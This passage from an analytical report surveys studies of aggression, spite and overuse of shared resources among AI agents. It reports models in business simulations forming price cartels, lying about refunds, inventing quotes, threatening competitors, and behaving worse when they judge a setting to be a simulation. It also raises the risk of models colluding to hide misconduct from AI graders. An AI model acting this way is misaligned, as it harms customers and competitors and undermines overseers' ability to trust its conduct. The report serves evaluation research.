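Suppose the grid supplies one apple every ten steps and two agents share the apples equally. Aiming takes ten steps, during which the attacker collects nothing and gives up half an apple. If the rival is then out for 25 steps, the attacker gains an extra 1.25 apples. If the rival is out for only 5 steps, the attacker gains a quarter of an apple, which is less than it gave up. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the attacker gains nothing by removing the rival, however long it is away.

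The sacrifice comes before the gain, so tagging is worthwhile only if the agent is patient enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the agent in this example values the sacrifice at 0.48 apples and the gain at 1.00. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are 0.33 and 0.16, so tagging is no longer worthwhile. Leibo and colleagues found that more patient agents in Gathering fired more, except where apples were so plentiful that no agent had a reason to fire. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, patience makes the threat of retaliation more effective.

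Retaliation did not make tagging self-defeating for the individual agent either. Leibo and colleagues paired agents from the most peaceful and the most aggressive conditions in every combination and recorded what each earned. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both agents earn more if neither fires than if both do. Two aggressive agents tend to tag each other in turn, so each still gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive rival never does. An agent that stopped firing while its rival continued would therefore earn less.

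By contrast, agents that learned from a larger store of past moves fired less, probably because extra experience helps more with dodging than with aiming.

### Larger networks

In the other game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase prey. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there because two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus or the distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner. Defecting in this game means hunting alone, which harms nobody, so it is not aggression.

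Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks led to more aggression in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack. They attribute both effects to larger networks' ability to learn harder skills. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. No one could have predicted this difference from the payoffs, because both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas.

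The result means that a small model may look harmless only because it has not learned to attack effectively. It does not show that more capable agents are generally more aggressive or more peaceful. On the shared server, a lock-out takes a single command, while agreeing on a timetable takes several messages and some trust. Aggression may therefore be easier to learn there, as defection is in Wolfpack, and more capable agents might cooperate more.

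### Scarcity among language model agents

Language models already have dispositions from earlier training, so scarcity can bring out aggression that they did not learn in the environment where it appears. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a grid world where agents use up energy and die when it reaches zero. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack. An attack killed the victim and gave its energy to the attacker. The instructions described the rules but set no goal, not even survival.

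In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Standing still used 1 unit per step, so killing the other agent could roughly double an agent's remaining time.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when the prompt called it a game | Shared energy (no mention of a game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
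| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these figures are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. With so few trials, the smaller differences may not be real, though the gap between GPT-4o and the Claude models probably is. Masumori and Ikegami associate aggression with the stronger models, yet GPT-4.1, which came out after GPT-4o, never attacked. For GPT-4o, calling the situation a game mattered almost as much as the choice of model.

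Agents can behave badly even when resources are plentiful. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compared scarce, moderate and abundant resources in a simulation where agents could share fairly or exploit resources in ways that harmed humans. Some models almost never chose the harmful option, while others chose it up to 36 times per simulation, even when resources were abundant.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied hardship in smaller steps. Sixteen Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents gathered food on a small grid for up to 60 turns. Each had to eat a fixed amount every turn or die. They could trade, or spend a token to injure another agent in the same cell. Pasichnyk ran the mildest setting twice and each of the others once.

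| Food needed per turn | Turns played | Attacks | Trades | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 76 and 85 | 11 and 12 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 63 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 60 | 61 | 29 | 2 |
| 6 | 58 | 39 | 16 | 1 |
| 7 | 20 | 19 | 8 | 1 |

The number of attacks fell as hardship increased, mostly because agents died sooner and had fewer chances to attack. Attacks made up about 12 per cent of actions in the mildest setting and 9 per cent in the harshest, so hunger does not seem to have made the agents more violent.

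Even in the mildest setting, however, food was scarce. The grid produced 24 units of food a turn, enough for twelve of the sixteen agents when each needed 2 and for only three when each needed 7. These runs therefore compare degrees of shortage and provide little evidence about how agents behave when food is plentiful. In the mildest setting, only three or four agents survived although there was food for twelve. Some probably gathered badly, but fighting likely caused more deaths than the shortage made unavoidable.

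In another run, Pasichnyk let agents reproduce if a partner agreed, and no agent attacked another. Pasichnyk suggests that agents avoided attacking potential mates. This is plausible, since an attacker would lose a potential partner. But the run also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and a way to send messages, and any of these could explain the absence of attacks.

The agents' instructions may matter more than scarcity. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models a limited supply of energy, which they used up by generating text and earned back by answering exam questions. Agents that answered the same question had to split the reward. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. Agents maximising their own energy never gave any away in the main experiment. Those maximising the total revived inactive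 agents, sometimes running out of energy themselves as a result. Agents maximising their own energy also more often recommended the same question to several others while avoiding it themselves.

In a separate test, an agent could spend 10 energy to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one of the five models used this sabotage, four times in all, and only when it was maximising its own energy. Hansen and colleagues also tested scarcity by halving the number of questions, but never combined it with sabotage. Scarcity might not have affected sabotage much, because sabotage used energy and earned none, so it would have been useful mainly to an agent that wanted to finish ahead of the others.

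### Selection by rank

Selection can favour finishing ahead of others even when no agent aims to. The economist Mark Schaffer showed this in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (1988). The usual test for evolutionary stability assumes a population so large that one newcomer hardly affects anyone else's average payoff. In a small population, a newcomer can gain an advantage by lowering the others' payoffs.

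Suppose N agents meet in pairs at random and all but one play X. The newcomer, which plays Y, meets only incumbents and earns E(Y, X). An incumbent meets the newcomer in one of every N − 1 meetings, so it earns

[E(X, Y) + (N − 2)E(X, X)]/(N − 1)

The newcomer spreads if it earns more than this. It can do this by raising its own payoff or by lowering E(X, Y), the payoff an incumbent gets from meeting it. If N is 2, the newcomer only has to earn more than its one opponent, which is also why extortion can survive in very small populations. As N grows, the formula approaches E(X, X), and harming incumbents no longer helps. Schaffer concluded that selection in a small population favours relative payoff, which is an agent's payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals.

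An act that harms both its user and its victim is known as spite. Suppose a command costs the agent that runs it 1 and costs one rival, chosen at random, 3. An agent would do better by its own aims never to run it. But if the cost to the user is c and the harm to the rival is h, a lone user lowers its rivals' average payoff by h/(N − 1). The command spreads if

h/(N − 1) > c

| Agents | User's payoff | Rivals' average payoff | Result |
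|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | Spreads |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | No advantage either way |
| 5 | −1 | −0.75 | Dies out |

The comparison comes out the same however many agents already use the command, so among three agents the command spreads to all of them. Each then loses 1 by running it and an average of 3 to the other two, for a total payoff of −4. An agent that stopped would improve to −3, but each of the others would improve to −2.5 because one fewer agent would be attacking them. The agent that stopped would then have the lowest payoff, so selection would remove it.

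The command is therefore self-defeating for each agent at every stage, yet it still takes over and persists. Every agent would do better by stopping, whatever the others did, whereas defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma do what is best for themselves.

N in the formula is the number of agents competing for the same places, which may be far smaller than the total in use. A developer with a million agents might test new versions in groups of three and keep the best of each group, in which case N would be three. Ranking favours spite only if the agents can affect one another's results, so testing each version separately would prevent this.

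Larger groups protect against aggression only when the harm falls on one rival or a few. If an act harms every rival by h and the attacker by c, it spreads whenever h exceeds c, whatever the size of the group. Crashing a shared service would be an example if the attacker depended on it a little less than the others did.

The sabotage option in *The Energy Society* would easily pass Schaffer's test. The easiest questions were worth 200 energy. A model that spoiled one a rival would have answered correctly would lose 10 energy and lower the average of its four rivals by 50. If the researchers had copied whichever model finished with the most energy, sabotage could have spread.

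### Firms that copy the leader

The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo found a similar effect in markets in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997). In his model, several firms make the same product. Each firm copies the output of whichever firm was most profitable in the last round, and occasionally a firm tries a different quantity at random. If these experiments are rare, in the long run the firms nearly always produce the quantity at which the price equals the cost of making one more unit.

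For example, suppose two firms can each make a unit for 4, and the market price is 16 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 4 units.

| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 and 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 7 | 15 and 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 6 | 10 and 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 5 | 6 and 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 4 | 0 and 0 |

A firm that raises its output to 5 loses 1 in profit, but its rival loses 4. The rival sees that the larger producer earns more and copies it. The same thing happens when a firm raises its output to 6, and profits disappear once both produce that much. If one firm then went to 7, the price would fall to 3, which is below cost, and that firm would lose more than its rival, so expansion stops. Vega-Redondo's result holds for any number of firms, because a lower price affects all of them.

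Producing more is ordinary competition rather than aggression, and buyers benefit from it. Comparing relative payoffs can therefore leave competitors worse off while helping the people they serve. The example also depends on the firms comparing themselves only with each other. A firm that remembered earning 16 could see that it was worse off earning 15, even though it was ahead of its rivals.

### Vending-Bench Arena

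Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, built a simulation in which language models face a contest of this kind. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers by email, setting prices and handling refunds. Its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to, trade with and pay one another. *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company, quotes one contest's instructions, which threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

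Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all turned to deceptive and power-seeking practices, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its examples include forming price cartels, lying about having paid refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Only the last could count as aggression, if it worked by threatening to cut off stock the competitor needed. The cartels and unpaid refunds mainly harmed customers.

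According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. The explanation does not mention cartels or threats, and the two models also differ in other ways, so the evidence that this training caused all of the misconduct is fairly weak.

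The misconduct also disappeared less completely than Anderson suggests. Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. It often threatened a price war against agents that broke the agreed price, and warned one competitor that it would "bleed out first". That threat was aggressive because it relied on the prospect of driving the competitor out of business.

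Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude. When it did, its reasoning tended to mention possible penalties, while the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had referred to ethics. A model that refuses to collude because of possible penalties may collude when it predicts none.

Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. The two models finished the solo test with these balances:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
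|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated less well. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and paid suppliers roughly twice as much. But part of the gap at maximum effort may have another cause, as Andon Labs suspects that the model's long reasoning filled its working memory, so it had to condense its records more often and forgot more. The 27 per cent gap at high effort is perhaps a better estimate of how much removing the training reduced performance.

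Removing one kind of training from one model did not permanently end the earlier conduct, some of which returned in the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 also invented a lower quote to pressure a supplier. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap this wide would still appear about one time in ten.

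### Whether misconduct won

Models that misbehaved did not reliably win. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called clean tactics. Altman had an interest in saying so, but Andon Labs' later tests had similar results. In five runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion, and it finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

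A different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, won a contest in July with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to the blogger Reece (2026), who quotes TechCrunch.

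Suppose 300 customers all bought the cheapest drink. If every seller had kept the agreement, each would have sold 100 bottles and made $65. By undercutting, Sol could sell 300 bottles and make $192, while its rivals made nothing until they responded. Undercutting once cannot account for a whole year's result, but it illustrates the incentive to break an agreement when only rank matters. A cartel that everyone respects helps all its members about equally, so it does little for any member's rank. A member gains rank by breaking the agreement first, or by using it against a seller outside the cartel.

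Opus 5 also broke truces, invented bids from suppliers and ignored refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. Both could be true if the audit seldom tests how a model treats competitors. Anderson notes that, apart from Vending-Bench Arena, system cards contain hardly any tests with several agents. The models also often identified their setting as a simulation, and Fable 5 used this to justify not paying refunds. They might therefore behave better with real customers.

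### Costs that do not count

The argument that aggression undermines itself holds only if the process that shapes an agent accounts for the losses its attacks lead to. In the game Gathering, training accounts for some of them. An agent that spends time out of the game collects fewer apples, so its estimates of future reward fall. But they fall for picking apples as well as for firing, because a hostile rival makes every action less rewarding. Firing can therefore remain the best action even though learning to fire has left both agents with less reward.

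Selection by rank compares an aggressor's losses with its rivals' losses, so it can favor an attack that leaves the aggressor worse off. Suppose an attack gains an agent 4 and causes damage of 10, half of it to the attacker. The attacker ends up 1 worse off, so the attack fails by the attacker's own aims. But its N − 1 rivals lose an average of 5/(N − 1). With two rivals, that is 2.5 each, and the attacker finishes 1.5 ahead of them. Selection would remove this attack only if there were more than five rivals.

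In Claude's case, people had to notice the training's downside, because it looked like a success when judged by bank balance alone. A developer who looked at nothing else would have kept it. Anthropic removed it after investigating how it affected the model's conduct.

Adding a penalty for misconduct to the score may not be enough to prevent it. Anderson warns that as long as misconduct brings high reward, a model monitored by an AI grader will be under pressure to misbehave more subtly, or even to collude with other models to hide it. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act, not on how much harm the act would do. If so, such a model is restrained by the risk of detection, which will shrink as models get better at concealment.

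## Using up a shared resource

Overusing a shared resource is the clearest case of a greedy strategy that destroys what it depends on, so this report covers it alongside aggression, although it is not itself aggression. An agent that empties a reserve it still needs is certain to suffer some of the harm, whereas an attack may harm only its victim.

### Why a resource can collapse suddenly

Many living resources regrow fastest when they are neither full nor nearly empty. A lake with few fish produces few young, and a crowded lake has no food for more. The standard formula for this is logistic regrowth:

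regrowth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

S is the current stock, K is the maximum stock, and r is the rate at which a very small stock grows. As S rises, the factor (1 − S/K) shrinks. The product of the two is zero at S = 0 and S = K and symmetric between them, so growth peaks at S = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the most users can take every round without shrinking the stock.

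Suppose an energy reserve holds up to 60 units, has a regrowth rate of 0.611 and starts half full. It can regrow by at most 0.611 × 60/4, or about 9.2 units a round. Four users together take 11 units a round, 20 per cent more than that maximum.

| Round | Stock at start | Regrowth | Taken | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 9.2 | 11 | 28.2 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 9.1 | 11 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 9.0 | 11 | 24.3 |
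| 4 | 24.3 | 8.8 | 11 | 22.2 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 8.5 | 11 | 19.7 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 8.1 | 11 | 16.8 |
| 7 | 16.8 | 7.4 | 11 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 13.2 | 6.3 | 11 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |

The stock shrinks by 1.8 units in the first round and by 6.6 in the ninth, although the users never take more than 11. Below half capacity, every loss reduces the next round's regrowth, which makes the next loss larger. The users still get everything they ask for through round nine, so a user that tracks only its own supply gets no warning. In round ten they get 3 units in total, and after that they get nothing, because an empty stock does not regrow.

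A small cut in demand is enough to prevent collapse if it comes early. If the users reduce their demand from 11 to 9 after the second round, regrowth just exceeds demand and the stock slowly climbs to 34. If they make the same cut one round later, regrowth is only 8.8 and the stock still collapses.

### GovSim

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language models a similar resource to manage. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses its catch, then sees what the others took and discusses it with them. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 11 tons instead of 10, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, which is less than the 55 tons the agents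 try to take in the fourth month. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

Emptying the lake at once gives each agent 20 tons, while taking 10 tons a month for a year gives it 120. Yet eight of the 13 models in the main comparison exhausted the resource in every run, usually in the first month. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full twelve months in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6.

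Much of this failure looks like miscalculation. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable one more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that were better at working out the sustainable catch made the resource last longer. Agents over-used the resource by about 22 per cent more without the monthly discussion. In most discussions, they settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

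The researchers also told each agent, in one sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues credit this to "universalization", the habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which many of them could not work out themselves, so part of the improvement may have come from having that number.

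A single greedy agent could still damage a group that had learned restraint. After three months, the researchers added an agent that was told to maximise its own profit and had not seen the earlier discussions. GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch per agent over the whole run fell from 66 tons to 35. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer caught a lot at first, then cut back after the others objected.

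Newer models do better when there is enough for everyone. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 all preserved a shared resource for twelve rounds in every run when no agent had special powers. GPT-5 took exactly the sustainable amount. But in a version with misrepresentation and one dominant agent, GPT-5 groups never reached the twelfth round and lasted 2.8 rounds on average. The dominant agent took 59 per cent of what the others had left.

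Scarcity is also still a problem. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran the GovSim fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of five agents needed 7 units of fish a round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings could not cover that. In the runs where agents could not make laws, the results were:

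| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch | Needed by five agents | Runs lasting 12 rounds | Runs lasting 12 rounds with nobody starving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 20% | 5% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 20% | 0% |

The second lake could have fed everyone, because it started out larger and the agents could have saved some of the early surplus. The third could not feed five by fishing alone, but its sustainable catch of 28 was enough for four. On average, fewer than one agent in five was left at the end. Removing a rival by tagging it or voting to exile it would have reduced demand, but the agents could do neither in these runs.

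### Draining an energy reserve

GovSim agents that talk to each other may fail because the discussion goes badly. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) removed the discussion and varied only how fast the resource regrew. Four copies of one model acted as households that produce some of their own electricity. Each needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had 7.25 from the day, leaving each household 2.75 kWh short and the group 11 kWh short. They shared a reserve that held up to 60 kWh, started half full and regrew by the logistic formula.

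Every round, each agent decided how much of its daytime surplus to store in its own battery and how much to give to the reserve. It also decided how much to request from the reserve at night and how much of its nightly demand to switch off, up to 3 kWh. If total requests exceeded what was in the reserve, every agent got the same fraction of its request and bought the rest from the grid at a high price. Heavy use and deep discharge also wore the reserve out and reduced its capacity.

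Each agent was instructed to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. It was not asked to cooperate or protect the reserve, but it was warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate or see one another's choices, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 in six settings, with ten runs per model in each, for a total of 180. Four settings differed only in the reserve's peak regrowth, which was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round, so demand was 80, 100, 110 or 120 per cent of the most the reserve could replace. The other two tested faster regrowth and greater reasoning effort.

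The main measure was the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve closed below half its capacity, averaged over all nights. A gap of 0 means the reserve never closed below half, and a gap of 1 would mean it closed empty every night.

| Demand as a share of peak regrowth | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
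| 120% | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The same models with the same instructions preserved the reserve when demand was at or below peak regrowth, but ran it down when demand was only 10 per cent above it. The difference is not due to chance, because for each model, every run at the two scarce levels had a larger gap than any run at the balanced level.

At the scarcest level, 29 of the 30 runs with low reasoning effort effectively emptied the reserve. On average, this first happened in round 14 for Grok, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT. In the calculation above, which has the same demand and regrowth but leaves out wear and contributions, the reserve is empty in round 10. The agents therefore held back somewhat or contributed some energy, but not enough to sustain the reserve.

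The consequences came late, with at least 93 per cent of grid purchases made in the second half. The agents bought between 17 and 40 kWh from the grid per run, depending on the model. These totals understate the loss because they exclude the demand that agents switched off once the reserve had failed.

More reasoning effort clearly helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Even with more reasoning, all three models on average let the reserve fall below half.

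### Impatience, distrust or misunderstanding

The agents could avoid collapse even though demand exceeded peak regrowth, because they could switch off some of their demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to find out whether doing so was in the agents' interest. In the first, a social planner chooses one policy for all four households to maximise the group's total service. In the second, which economists call open access, each household maximises its own service and ignores its effect on the others. Both benchmarks count a kWh bought from the grid as a loss of 1 and a kWh switched off as a loss of 0.5, and apply a discount factor to later rounds.

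At a discount factor of 0.95, the reserve stayed at or above half capacity in both benchmarks at all four levels of supply. Even self-interested households would have preserved it. At 0.90 the planner still did so, but the open-access households did not. Their reserve gaps were:

| Discount factor | Demand 110% of peak | Demand 120% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 |
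| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| 0.94 and above | 0 | 0 |

Grok's results are close to those of self-interested households with a discount factor of 0.90. Gemini's correspond to a factor between 0.90 and 0.91, and GPT's to one between 0.91 and 0.92. The failure therefore resembles impatience, and selfishness alone does not explain it.

A simplified calculation shows why patience matters so much. To hold the reserve at 30 at the scarcest level, the four agents must together switch off 1.83 kWh a round, or 0.46 each, and each loses 0.23 by doing so. Suppose three of them do this and the fourth keeps drawing its full 2.75. The reserve then runs out in round 22, after which the fourth agent has to switch off 2.75 a round and loses 1.375 each time. At a discount factor of 0.95, this later loss is equivalent to losing 0.47 in every round from the start, about twice the loss from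 restraint. At 0.90 it is equivalent to only 0.15, so draining the reserve is the better choice. The two losses are equal at a discount factor of about 0.92.

Over-use is thus individually self-defeating for a patient agent with restrained partners. If the other three drain the reserve, however, the same agent may do best to join them. The reserve will be empty in round 10, and to save it alone the agent would have to switch off the whole 1.83. It would lose 0.92 a round by doing so, while the collapse is equivalent to a loss of 0.87 a round at a discount factor of 0.95. Over-use is then self-defeating collectively rather than individually. Four patient agents that each expected the others to drain the reserve could therefore have emptied it, just as four impatient ones would.

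No single degree of impatience fits all the results either. In the setting with faster regrowth, where demand was again 120 per cent of the peak, open-access households with a discount factor of 0.90 had a gap of only 0.193, while the models' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72. To explain those gaps by impatience, the models would have to be much less patient there than in the main settings, although their instructions were the same.

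Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth and a failure to coordinate as possible causes other than how the models value the future, which they do not claim to have measured. Two features of the experiment make a poor grasp of regrowth quite likely. The instructions stated that more energy flows in "when the reserve has room", which is true only above half capacity, and every run began at half. Each agent also saw only the reserve's current state and that day's expected inflow, with no record of earlier rounds, so it could not see that the inflow was shrinking.

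The agents did not know how long a run would last, so one that wrongly expected a short run could have had good reason to drain the reserve. In the simplified calculation, which leaves out discounting, draining the reserve leaves the group with a smaller shortfall than preserving it if the run ends within 11 rounds. Over 24 rounds, draining leaves the group 162 kWh short, compared with 44 kWh for preserving.

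Other models and other rules might give different results. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are the small versions of their families, no run mixed models, and the agents were not allowed to communicate, although communication had helped most in GovSim. The benchmarks are also approximate, since they consider only households that contribute, request and switch off fixed fractions.

### Large groups

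An agent that over-uses a shared resource bears about a quarter of the future loss in a group of four, and a smaller share in a larger group. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, Vahmian and Paarporn (2026) analysed a resource shared by several populations, each with its own decision-maker, and found that adding populations lowers the equilibrium level of the resource, though not always to zero.

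*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* includes a common-pool game in which every agent takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice that share in each of 20 rounds. The remaining stock then regrows logistically. If every agent is restrained, a full stock recovers completely, but if every agent takes the double share in one round, the resource is permanently gone.

If one agent in a group of four takes a double share from a full stock, the stock recovers to only 84 per cent of capacity, so the agent's next restrained catch is 16 per cent smaller. In a group of 64, its next catch is less than 1 per cent smaller. If every agent is restrained from then on, the one extra share loses the agent about a third of a share over all later rounds in the small group, and under 2 per cent of a share in the large one. The agent therefore gains from over-use in both cases unless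 the others respond. But agents in this game see only how many others were restrained, not which ones, so they cannot single out an over-user.

The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies as computer programs. Some instructions asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and others asked for a selfish one. They then simulated 2,000 rounds in which 512 users could copy the model and attitude of a user with a higher payoff.

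| Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Share of the best possible total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

When groups are small, some contain only restrained agents by chance. These agents earn so much more than those in other groups that users copy them, even though a restrained agent does worse than an over-user within a mixed group. When groups are large, all-restrained groups are too rare to have this effect.

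The high payoff in small groups came partly from selfish strategies. Selfish Gemini strategies made up 41 per cent of the final population there, because Gemini's strategies sustained small groups whatever their attitude. A group of 64 Gemini strategies, however, achieved only about half of the best possible total, even when all of them were collective. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every size. A test with four agents can therefore be a poor guide to how a model will treat a resource shared by dozens.

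Large groups of learning agents can preserve a resource if their learning rule keeps them from discovering that they could gain by over-using it. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) changes the usual rule so that agents update their estimates only after steps in which all of them chose the same action. An agent can then compare a small catch by everyone with a large catch by everyone, but it never learns what happens when it alone takes more. In the GovSim fishery, groups of up to 200 agents using this rule sustained the stock and caught equal amounts, while more conventional learners did worse.

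The method has to be modified for large groups. If 200 agents each chose at random between two catches, all would match about once in 2^199 steps. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore give the agents a common source of random choices so that they explore together. They acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to defection, since a single ordinary learner in the group could take more. The method is better suited to a developer who controls every agent than to an open network.

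### Congestion

Some shared resources, such as a server's processing time, can't be depleted. The same amount is available every second regardless of past use, and any unused time is lost. Too much demand still does harm, but the resource recovers as soon as demand falls. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this pattern "competitive resource overreach", in which many agents make requests that are reasonable individually but together exceed the limit. It distinguishes this from monopolisation, in which a few agents capture most of a scarce resource.

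In an extreme example from Anthropic's experiment, agents flooded the job queue with about 20,000 requests for every job accepted. Anthropic reports that this happened when the agents had no other way to coordinate, and suggests a central forum where they could agree on rules. It treats the flood as another case of copies of one model acting alike.

Such flooding can be each agent's best reply to the others. Suppose a server can perform 1,000 operations a second. Answering a request takes 1 operation, even if the answer is no, and running a job takes 10. Ten agents compete, and each gets jobs in proportion to the requests it sends. If each sends 10 requests a second, the server has 900 operations left and runs 90 jobs, 9 per agent. An agent that sends 20 requests instead gets about 16 jobs. Each agent has an incentive to send more until all of them send 90. By then the server spends 900 operations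 on answering requests and runs only 10 jobs, one per agent. Every agent is worse off than when all sent 10 requests, but an agent that went back to 10 on its own would get only about a fifth of a job a second.

The crawlers that knocked code-hosting sites offline were probably in a similar position. Suppose a site can serve 1,000 pages a minute and 20 crawlers each request 60. The total is 1,200, and the site crashes. If one crawler stopped, the others would still request 1,140, and the site would still crash. Each crawler loses access during the crash but keeps whatever it has already copied. Most of the harm falls on the people who run and use the site, and it may not show up in the crawlers' results. A crawler's operator might not even find out that the crawler had contributed to the crash.

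More sophisticated agents do not necessarily cause less congestion. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Varied models that adapted through trial and error overloaded the resource more often than identical simple agents when it could serve fewer than half of them, and less often when it could serve more than about half. But Johnson had set the simple agents to request access at the rate that matched the resource's capacity, and the other agents did not know that capacity. The comparison may therefore measure the value of knowing the capacity as much as any harm from sophistication.

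Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one user, it was overloaded 91.5 per cent of the time, yet one type of agent won 84 per cent of its rounds. Whenever the resource was overloaded, agents that held back scored a point and agents that tried to use it lost one. The winners were therefore mostly agents that stayed away, so their success is not evidence that grabbing the resource works.

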